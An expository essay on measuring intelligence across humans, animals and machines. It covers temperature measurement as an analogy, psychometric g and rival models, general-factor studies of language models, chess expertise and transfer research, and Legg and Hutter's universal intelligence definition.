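# Can intelligence be measured apart from the creatures it was first seen in, and does playing chess well show it?

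## The two questions and the terms they need

Intelligence is a general name for what people use to reason, learn and solve unfamiliar problems. Psychologists began building tests for it in the early twentieth century, and most of what they know about measuring it comes from studying people. Computer scientists later applied the word to machines. Chess became a favourite test because people who play it well are thought to be clever. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, the obvious question was whether the machine was intelligent or only very good at chess.

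That puzzle contains two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether "intelligence" names a property that we could separate from human beings and look for in an octopus or a computer program. This is a question about abstraction, which means picking out one feature of some things and treating it as a property that other things could also have. The second is whether a high score at a task such as chess is good evidence of that property, which is a question about measurement. Answering yes to either question doesn't commit someone to answering yes to the other. For example, someone could believe that machines could be intelligent and still think chess is a poor sign of it, while someone else could think chess is an excellent sign of intelligence in people but a worthless one in machines.

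### How temperature came loose from touch

Scientists have made this kind of abstraction before, with temperature. For most of history people could judge temperature only by how hot or cold things felt, which also depends on the material, the surface, the movement of the air and the state of one's own hand. Norsen (2010) points out in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change* that a block of metal and a block of wood left outside on a winter night have the same temperature in the morning but don't feel equally cold. Nobody could isolate temperature from the other factors without an instrument. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo used an early thermometer to show that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, which is the opposite of how it feels.

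Early thermometers had no common scale. *Evolution of temperature measurement* (Machin, 2024) describes how Santorio, a professor of medicine at Padua, made a scale by marking the water level in a glass tube when he applied snow to the bulb, and again when he applied a candle flame. Other makers used the melting point of butter or the temperature of a deep cellar under the Paris Observatory. One surviving thermometer from 1754 has eighteen scales.

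Even with agreed fixed points, thermometers gave different readings in between. Lecture slides from NYU (New York University) reproduce a table by the philosopher Hasok Chang that compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, each marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling. In the same conditions, the mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, the alcohol 44 and the water 26. Nobody could check which was right, because thermometers were the only way to measure the true temperature.

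In the 1840s, the French experimenter Henri Regnault tested which kinds of thermometer agreed with others of their own kind. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass drifted more than 5°C apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. This showed that the air thermometer was more consistent, but not that it was correct. Agreement between instruments that work on different principles is more convincing, and Claude Pouillet had found some in 1837. NYU slides report that Pouillet used an electrical thermometer, a junction of bismuth and copper, to measure the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C, and that six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that figure.

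This is somewhat circular, since people were using the instruments to refine the concept and the concept to judge the instruments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports Chang's answer that the circularity is harmless as long as each round corrects the last and the whole becomes more coherent.

Then came the explanation. By about the 1860s physicists could identify the temperature of a gas with the average energy of its moving molecules:

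average of ½mv² = (3/2)kT

Here m is the mass of a molecule, v its speed, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k a constant of nature. The equation also explains how a thermometer works. Collisions even out the average molecular energy between an object and the fluid in the tube. When the fluid's molecules speed up, they need more room to keep the pressure constant, so the fluid expands. Ludwig Boltzmann's work later allowed a deeper definition, T = dE/dS, the energy it takes to raise a system's entropy by one unit. Entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. That definition of temperature doesn't involve molecules, so Max Planck could apply it to radiation in an empty cavity, and astronomers can give a temperature to the surface of a star from its light. Norsen thinks the concept kept the same meaning throughout,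 while people learned more about a property they had been measuring since the 1600s.

Thermometers became fairly reliable well before anyone could say with confidence what they measured, so the lack of an accepted theory of intelligence does not prove that the tests measure nothing.

### What intelligence would need

For intelligence to be measurable in the way temperature is, it would have to be distinct from how clever a person or machine seems. Tests built on different principles would have to give consistent results, for nonhumans as well as humans. Eventually, researchers would need a theory that explains why the tests agree and how to apply the concept to systems nobody has tested yet.

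Part of this already exists for people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise in a statistical "general factor". Test scores also predict other outcomes, including longevity, job performance and academic success (Pothos and Widdows, 2025, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*). Sherry (2011), in *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement*, traces how temperature, which could at first only be ranked as hotter or colder, became a true quantity. Sherry thinks this history is a better guide to mental attributes than the formal theory of measurement.

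Joel Michell argues that psychologists have never seriously tested the assumption that mental attributes are quantities, a criticism set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that the statistical models behind modern tests make predictions that could fail, so a good fit is indirect evidence that the attribute is a quantity. This reply is partly convincing, but a good fit does not show which attribute the test measures, and a fit among human test-takers is not evidence about other kinds of system. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that some concepts, such as poverty, have too many sides for a single number to capture without loss. Intelligence may be one of these concepts, in which case we should not hope to measure it on a single scale.

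With machines the work is at an earlier stage. AI researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that these are often ad hoc and lack a coherent theory, which makes it hard to compare systems. More encouragingly, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) holds that people and AI systems tend to err on the same questions, provided researchers have a good proxy for each question's difficulty. That would be a little like Pouillet's agreement between unlike instruments. But the shared errors would prove nothing if researchers chose the proxy because it made the errors line up.

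The comparison with temperature is also imperfect, because intelligence may be a different kind of property. Temperature, like mass, is a physical property, meaning that a thing's physical state fixes it. A functional property depends on what a thing does. Being a clock is one example, since a sundial and a quartz watch both qualify, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives another, a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice. Many philosophers think mental states are functional too, a view known as functionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), this view holds that something is a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in the system it belongs to, whatever that system's internal make-up.

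If intelligence is functional, a computer's lack of neurons does not count against it. Even a physical property can be realized differently in different materials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that temperature is one thing at the microscopic level in a gas and another in a solid, and that even a vacuum can have a temperature. But tests of a functional property lack a guarantee that physics provides for thermometers. Two bodies left in contact settle at the same temperature, so working thermometers in the same bath should give the same reading. No known law links chess scores to vocabulary scores in this way. They may go together in people because people share a type of brain and much of their upbringing, but an engineer can build a machine that has one ability without the other.

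### Performance, capacity and the Elo rating

A performance is what a system achieved on a given task under given conditions. A capacity is the lasting ability that people take the performance as evidence for. An exam score can overstate a pupil's capacity if the pupil saw the paper beforehand, or understate it if the pupil had a fever. Specialists in measurement similarly distinguish an instrument's reading from the conclusion drawn about the object. A thermometer in direct sunlight gives a definite reading, but that reading is a bad guide to the air temperature.

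Most people use the word "intelligence" to mean a broad capacity, so the interesting evidence for it is transfer, which is success at new kinds of task that comes from ability gained on others. A person who learns to read a map of London, for example, can usually read one of Paris. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that measuring skill at particular tasks does little to advance the development of broad abilities, and that comparing the highest skill two systems have reached does not compare their intelligence. It proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. This definition is contestable, since a person can learn slowly and still come to understand a great deal, but it takes account of learning efficiency, which a single high score leaves out.

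Chess offers an unusually clean measure of performance. The Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, puts players on a scale of strength by their results against each other. A win counts 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A is rated 2000 and B is rated 1800. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. In a hundred games, A should score about 76 points and B about 24. With a lead of 400 rating points, the ratio of expected scores is about 10 to 1. When results differ from the expected score, the rating system raises or lowers the players' ratings to match.

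The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale. A player rated 2000 is therefore not twice as strong as one rated 1000. Psychologists use a closely related formula, the Rasch model, which relates the odds of a correct answer to a person's ability and the question's difficulty. In chess, the opponent's rating takes the place of the question's difficulty.

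The formula also has no term for what a player is made of. People and programs that play each other under the same rules get ratings on one scale. So chess strength is already a successful abstraction, a functional property that was first applied to human players and now applies equally well to software. The rating cannot show whether the ability behind it extends to anything other than chess.

### Turing's replacement question

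The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a wider test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a game. Answering the question from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would require a survey of how people use the words, like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. In the game, a man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. The interrogator must work out from typed answers which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

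Typing hides looks and voice, which gave Turing the fairly sharp line he wanted between physical and intellectual capacities. He also gave little weight to the fact that computers and brains both use electricity, since Charles Babbage had designed a fully mechanical computer a century earlier. He recommended looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. This is a functional answer to the question about abstraction, and historians of functionalism count Turing among its forerunners.

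Conversation also lets the interrogator change subjects. Turing's sample questions include requests for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. Follow-up questions can expose a candidate who has learned something "parrot fashion", as in an oral examination. Because the game tests performance in many fields and a chess match tests it in only one, the game supports a safer inference to capacity.

The weakness of Turing's test is that it keeps the human being as the standard. The answer to his specimen sum is wrong by a hundred, presumably on purpose, because he expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid being identified. A machine might also think in a way quite unlike a person. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine passes. Passing would therefore be evidence of thinking, but failing would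 show very little. The measurement of temperature was at a comparable stage when people still judged thermometers by whether they matched the feeling of warmth.

### Three questions for any score

At the end of the paper, Turing suggested chess as one possible starting point for machines and teaching a machine to speak English as another, and thought researchers should try both. They have since tried those and many other tasks, and each success has led to claims about intelligence. Three questions help in judging such claims.

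To interpret a score, we need to know what was measured and in what kind of system. An Elo rating is based on results against a pool of opponents, and an examination mark is based on answers to a list of questions. Either score may mean different things for a person, whose abilities tend to occur together, and for a machine built for the task.

One question is whether the score predicts success elsewhere. Answering it requires evidence from other kinds of tasks, performed by the same kind of system. Test scores correlate with job performance in people, but that does not show that they will in software.

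A high score may have causes other than intelligence, such as memorised answers, a great deal of fast calculation, help from the people who set the system up, or a flaw in the scoring. Like the sunlit thermometer's reading, a score can be accurate but have the wrong cause. A high score supports a claim of intelligence only to the extent that these other causes would have been unlikely to produce it.

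## Intelligence tests and chess skill in people

Psychologists first separated intelligence from particular skills by studying correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation is 0 if knowing a person's score on one test doesn't help predict their score on the other, and 1 if every increase in one score comes with a proportional increase in the other.

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used correlations to find out whether people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. He tested 123 people, most of them children at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. To test the senses, he measured the smallest difference in pitch, brightness or weight that a child could judge correctly about eight times in ten. He didn't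 want to decide in advance which mental activity counted as intelligence, so he used four stand-ins for it: rank in school examinations, the same rank adjusted for age, the teachers' opinion of who was bright, and common sense outside school. To measure common sense, he asked the oldest child in one village group to rank the others.

At the preparatory school, every correlation was positive. Marks in classics correlated with marks in French at 0.83, with marks in mathematics at 0.70, and even with the ability to tell musical notes apart at 0.66. Spearman concluded that every test draws partly on one general ability, which psychologists now call g, and partly on something specific to that test.

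His samples were tiny, but the basic finding has held up. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A single general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores, though researchers disagree about why the tests correlate.

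### Three explanations of the same correlations

Suppose a large group of people takes tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzle-solving. Vocabulary correlates with arithmetic at 0.72 and with puzzles at 0.63, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.56. On Spearman's account, each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

The loading is the test's correlation with g. The specific parts have nothing to do with each other, so two tests correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for vocabulary, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for puzzles reproduce the numbers exactly:

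0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

This exact fit is weak evidence for the theory, because three loadings can be chosen to match almost any three positive correlations. A fourth test makes the theory easier to refute, since four loadings must then match six correlations. If the fourth test had a loading of 0.6, it would have to correlate with the others at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42. Real sets of tests roughly follow this pattern, although psychologists usually need extra factors for groups of similar tests.

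The data do not require a general ability, however. According to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised this as early as 1914. Imagine that the mind contains 10,000 small processes, which Thomson called bonds, and that being strong in one makes a person no more likely to be strong in another. The vocabulary test draws on a random 81 per cent of them, arithmetic on 64 per cent and puzzles on 49 per cent, and a person's score is the total strength of the processes that the test uses. Vocabulary then uses 8,100 processes and arithmetic 6,400, and by chance they share about 5,184. The correlation is the number they share, divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

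5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 5,184 / 7,200 = 0.72

The same calculation gives 3,969 / 6,300 = 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. These are Spearman's numbers, but this imaginary population has no general ability. The three tests are correlated because they draw on overlapping sets of the ten thousand unrelated abilities.

The two models are even closer than this. If we add up all 10,000 processes for each person, the total correlates with the three tests at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so it behaves just like g in the calculations. *Measuring mental capacity*, a paper that shows how to fit Thomson's model to data, calls the two models statistically indistinguishable, though they imply very different things about how the brain works. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, concludes that Thomson merely restated Spearman's ideas from another starting point,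 and notes that Thomson never claimed to describe how the mind physically operates.

The models imply different results if someone changed a mind. If there is one general ability, improving it should raise every score. If there are thousands of processes, as Thomson proposed, improving a few hundred should help only a little, and only on the tests that use them. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck argued against Thomson by pointing out that brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, and that some narrow tests, which should use few processes, have high loadings on g. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues are not sure how robust these findings are (*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, 2017).

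Han van der Maas and other colleagues had proposed a third explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, for example, and reasoning helps the child work out what new words mean. The model comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit each other:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

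Here xᵢ is the current level of one ability, aᵢ is its rate of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is how much another ability, xⱼ, helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. A person's limits depend on genes and environment, but the limit for one ability is unrelated to the limit for another.

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2, each stops growing when it equals its own limit plus a fifth of the other ability. Someone with a high limit for one therefore ends up with more of both. If the two limits are uncorrelated and vary equally between people, the abilities end up correlating at 2 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. With more abilities, the model can produce exactly the same correlations as a single factor, and van der Maas and colleagues say that weak links between a few of the abilities are enough. Gilles Gignac has objected that g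 is already stable at age three, when abilities have had little time to help each other. Van der Maas and Kee-Jan Kan dispute his premise.

Spearman thought g was like temperature, which causes different thermometers to give similar readings. On Thomson's account or the mutualist one, g is more like an economic index, which summarises many figures that rise and fall together but doesn't cause any company to do well. Agreement between tests cannot settle which view is right. Physicists eventually traced the agreement between thermometers to the motion of molecules. Psychologists have suggested brain size, working memory and processing speed as the basis of g, but after more than a century they have reached no consensus.

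### Gould's charge, and what test scores predict

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould brought this dispute to a wide public in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused Spearman and his followers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as a thing. Gould argued that they had calculated a summary of some correlations and then talked as if they had found something in the head. He also pointed out that the mathematics doesn't require putting a general factor first. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone described the same kind of data with several separate abilities.

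Defenders of g reply that it is too consistent and too useful to be an artefact. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites a finding that general factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlate with each other at more than 0.95. So g doesn't depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses, at least among the kinds psychologists tend to use.

The general factor, g, also predicts performance at school and work. Ian Deary and colleagues, in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), followed more than 70,000 English children. The general factor in their test scores at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in their examination results at 16. The evidence about work is weaker. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated in 1998 that general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.51, but Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to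 0.31 in 2022 because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the limited range of people in their samples. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) reports that measuring more specific abilities as well as g improves long-term forecasts.

This is good evidence that the tests measure something, but it does little to answer Gould's main charge, because an index can predict things too. A credit score helps a bank predict who will default on a loan, but nobody thinks it measures a single thing inside the borrower. Some of the school correlation is also unsurprising, since both the tests and the examinations require children to read questions and answer them under time pressure.

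Whether g is one cause or the sum of thousands may not matter for practical purposes, because a test that takes an hour or two can help predict how a person will do at quite different tasks years later in either case. It matters more when we apply the concept to something other than a person. We could look for g elsewhere if it were a single known mechanism, but if it is a summary of how human abilities happen to correlate, we have to check whether abilities correlate in the same way in each new kind of system.

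### Do animals have a general factor?

Animals don't go to school, so studying them helps test whether general intelligence depends on schooling. In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence. For example, a mouse that learns one kind of task quickly tends to learn others quickly too. Ilić and Gignac cite further studies that report a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

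Burkart and colleagues caution that a statistical factor isn't automatically intelligence, and that researchers still need to validate it, especially in primates. Some animals might do better on every task for other reasons. A hungry animal will try harder whenever the reward is food, and a bold one will approach strange apparatus sooner.

The correlations are also weaker in animals than in people. Poirier and colleagues, in *How General Is Cognitive Ability in Non-Human Animals?* (2020), combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and got an average of about 0.19, less than half the usual human figure. They consider this weak support for general intelligence in animals. Some of the gap may arise because animals are hard to test reliably, and random error in scores pushes correlations towards zero.

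So the idea of general intelligence seems to apply outside our own species, though not very strongly. Even with perfect results, separate general factors for mice and people could not show how much more intelligent people are than mice, because each factor describes how the members of one group differ from one another.

### Do language models have one?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Thousands now exist, so researchers can treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 models and 12 tests, ranging from school mathematics to medical knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. Both figures are higher than in people.

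That doesn't make the models more generally intelligent than people. The benchmarks were much longer than most human tests, which reduces random error, and a program doesn't get tired or anxious. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation dropped to 0.63. Their study also included no tests of spatial ability, and a narrower set of tests makes a general factor look stronger.

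Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. Psychologists similarly distinguish fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallised ability, which includes knowledge such as vocabulary. Pothos and Widdows note that in people, fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows. A model trained on much of the internet may have a great deal of crystallised ability, and most of the 12 tests were better at detecting crystallised ability than fluid ability.

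More recent studies find the same general pattern in newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard to study 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, some of which imitate paid professional work. The average correlation was 0.79.

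A third factor that raises every score could explain the correlations. In a school with pupils from five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. To allow for age, Spearman compared each boy's rank in examinations with his rank in age. A boy who was 20th in the examination and 22nd in age came out ahead of one who was 15th and 16th. Language models differ from each other far more than classmates do. If larger training runs improve every skill, all the benchmarks will correlate, even if the skills have nothing else in common.

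Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the results of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. One factor dominated the results and correlated with the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Kearns regards this factor as largely a proxy for size. But removing the effect of size only lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, about as high as in people.

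A rough calculation also suggests that model size doesn't fully explain the correlations between tasks. If two tasks had nothing in common except that larger models do better at both, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with size. In Kearns's data, size explains between 12 and 52 per cent of the variation on each task, so each task's correlation with size is between about 0.35 and 0.72. Even two tasks at the top of that range would correlate at only about 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72), which is below the actual average of 0.64.

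The number of parameters is a crude measure of a training run, however, because developers can also use more text, better text and more computation. They often don't publish these details for the newest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date as a stand-in for everything that has improved over time. The first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the size of this drop is very uncertain because there were only 96 configurations. For 58 models, Zhu also knew how much computation the developers had used in training. Among these, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and computation lowered it by only 9.3. Zhu thinks this is probably because later models are also larger, so the two adjustments overlap. When Krakauer adjusted for release date in 19 older models on five benchmarks,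 the main component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

Larger training runs and later release dates therefore explain a good deal of the general factor in language models, but probably not all of it. The rest could come from similar training text, similar designs, developers all trying to do well on the same benchmarks, or a broad ability that some models have more of. Statistical adjustment can't rule out such an ability, and may even hide it. If a larger training run gives a model a broad ability, removing the effect of size also removes the effect of that ability.

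Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. The main component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among those from the next six months. Each group had only seven models, so this is suggestive at best. Krakauer also subtracts the main component from the scores and finds that the remainders are mostly negatively correlated, as if models had to give up one skill to gain another. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when five tests contribute almost equally to the main component, each model's remainders have to add up to roughly zero. They will therefore correlate at about −0.25 on average whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's average is −0.24.

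All these studies also sample only language models, which their developers wanted to be good at many things. The general factor among these models reflects how people currently build them. If we added pocket calculators and chess programs to the sample, the correlations would shrink, because a calculator is excellent at arithmetic but can't answer history questions.

### Does a benchmark need a single trait behind it?

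People who rank models by a single score often assume that the score reflects one underlying trait. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, call this assumption "realism" and argue that evaluators should drop it, along with "stability", the assumption that there is a fixed set of tasks worth mastering. They keep only "generality", the aim that a system do well at a wide range of tasks.

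They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot to succeed at all three games. The second prepares a robot for only handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three games and doesn't find one. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a single trait. But they assume that the third engineer's search fails, so the example isn't evidence against such a trait.

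Dhar and colleagues also present evidence that benchmarks said to measure intelligence predict little. In their charts, models that do better on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, don't reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Zhu found that other benchmarks predicted much better. When Zhu held out a benchmark of professional or agentic work, models' average scores on the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation in their scores on it. Using three factors instead of the average raised this only to 81 per cent. So a single number can summarise a model well, at least among current models and on tests of this kind. But Thomson's example shows that it can do so even if no single trait underlies the scores.

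The proposed replacement has problems of its own. Dhar and colleagues plot a model's success rate ψ against the difficulty h of the tasks, and define generality as 1/S, where

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the model solves. The idea is that a general system should succeed at everything up to some level and then decline cleanly. But for a system that solves every task up to difficulty H and none beyond it, S² works out as H³/12, which grows with H. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 4 would therefore get one-eighth of the generality score of a system that gives up at difficulty 1. The criticism of realism is sound even so. A leaderboard can be useful without anyone knowing what causes the scores, but people who use it to say that one model is more intelligent than another are claiming more than the correlations show.

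### What chess masters remember

Chess is a more specific skill than anything in an intelligence test, and psychologists have long studied it. The best-known experiment is in *Perception in Chess* (1973), by William Chase and Herbert Simon, who followed up earlier work by the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it from memory. The positions came from the middle of real games and had about 25 pieces. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4.

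Chase and Simon then used boards with the pieces scattered at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players remembered only a few pieces. So the master didn't have an unusually good memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that the master recognised familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as a single item, or chunk. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

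Three players is a very small sample, but the main result has held up well. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon looked at later experiments and found that stronger players do keep a small advantage on random boards. This fits the theory, since even a random arrangement will contain a few familiar patterns by chance. In a 1978 study, Michelene Chi compared children who played chess with adults who mostly didn't. The children remembered chess positions better than the adults did, but remembered lists of digits less well.

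A chess rating, then, partly measures a player's large store of patterns that are useful only in chess. A master still has to find good moves in positions that nobody has seen before, so having this store isn't the same as memorising the answers to a test. But a spectacular performance in chess can come from knowledge that doesn't help with anything else.

### Are good chess players more intelligent?

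Better chess players score higher on intelligence tests, on average, but the relationship is weak. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues, in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016), combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated with fluid reasoning at 0.24, and the correlations for knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed were almost the same. The correlation was 0.35 for numerical ability and 0.13 for visual and spatial ability.

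A correlation of 0.24 means that intelligence-test scores account for about 6 per cent of the variation in chess skill. Suppose a player is better at chess than about 98 per cent of a group, or two standard deviations above its average. The best guess is that this player's IQ is about 7 points above the group's average, but there would be many exceptions.

The correlation with fluid reasoning was 0.32 among young players but only 0.11 among adults, and it was lower among players with official ratings than among those without. One possible reason is that intelligence helps most while people are learning the game, and experience matters more later. Another possible reason is selection. If people who find chess difficult tend to give up, rated players would differ less in intelligence, so it would predict their skill less well. Similarly, height helps people get into professional basketball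 but is less useful for predicting who scores most among the professionals, because nearly all of them are tall. In support of the selection explanation, Giovanni Sala and colleagues found in 2017 that chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on cognitive tests, though the comparison covered only 485 people.

Practice matters a great deal, but it doesn't explain everything. Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 Argentine chess players in 2007. One reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another needed more than 23,000. Intelligence could explain some of that difference, but so could starting age, teaching and motivation.

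Even in people, then, chess skill is a poor substitute for an intelligence test. It gives some information about intelligence because people learn chess with the same brain they use for everything else, and those who learn many things easily have a small advantage. That reason doesn't apply to a program built only for chess.

### Do chess lessons improve anything else?

If chess trains a general ability, people who learn it should get better at other things, an effect called transfer. A correlation between chess skill and other abilities isn't enough to establish transfer, because clever children may be more likely to take up chess. To test for it, researchers have to teach some children chess and compare them with others who don't learn it.

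Sala and Gobet, in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), combined 24 studies with more than 5,000 pupils. Those who had chess lessons did better afterwards by about a third of a standard deviation overall, with effects of 0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading. But almost none of the studies gave the comparison group a different new activity. Children may work harder because they have an enthusiastic visitor and a break from normal lessons, in which case drama or draughts might have helped just as much.

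In the largest trial, *Chess in Schools* (2016), John Jerrim and colleagues evaluated a programme in 100 English primary schools with about 4,000 pupils aged nine and ten. They chose half of the schools at random to receive 30 hours of chess lessons from trained tutors. A year after the lessons ended, the two groups' results in the national mathematics tests differed by 0.01 standard deviations, which is effectively zero. There was no benefit in reading or science either. The trial can't rule out a short-lived improvement that faded before the tests, or a benefit from years of serious play. But it is much better evidence of what ordinary chess lessons do than the small studies are, and its result is far below the average that Sala and Gobet had found.

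Sala and Gobet then ran two experiments, published in 2017, with the kind of comparison that most earlier studies lacked. In one, 233 pupils either learned chess for 25 hours, played draughts or had their usual lessons. In the other, which had 52 pupils, the Asian board game Go replaced draughts. Neither experiment found a significant advantage for chess in solving mathematical problems. The second was too small to detect a modest effect, but the first is consistent with the English trial.

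The same is true of other kinds of training. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and colleagues reviewed the evidence on several of them, including music lessons, video games and memory exercises. People improved at what they practised and sometimes at very similar tasks. Once the reviewers allowed for weak comparison groups and for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect on dissimilar skills was about zero. This fits Chase and Simon's account of expertise, since recognising chess patterns such as a castled king does not help someone add fractions.

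## A formula for the intelligence of any machine

Correlations between human abilities are a poor guide to machines, so some computer scientists have tried to define intelligence without referring to people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a single equation to measure the intelligence of any system, whether a person, an insect or a chatbot.

Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions of intelligence. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test, emphasised adapting to circumstances, and others emphasised learning from experience or solving new problems. Most of these definitions describe an individual pursuing goals in partly unfamiliar surroundings. Legg and Hutter therefore defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. They didn't want a scale like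 IQ, which compares a person with other people, because the machines available for comparison keep changing.

### How the formula works

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment responds with something to observe and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Rewards are useful because many agents don't understand instructions. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog, but can give it a treat when it does the right thing. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and earns a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

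V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ. Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. They include every such environment that a computer could simulate. That covers games, mazes and, as far as anyone knows, the physical world, since all known laws of physics can be simulated in principle.

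There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and its next number is 58. Both rules fit the evidence, so people who answer 10 are relying on a preference for simplicity. Legg and Hutter regard that preference as part of intelligence.

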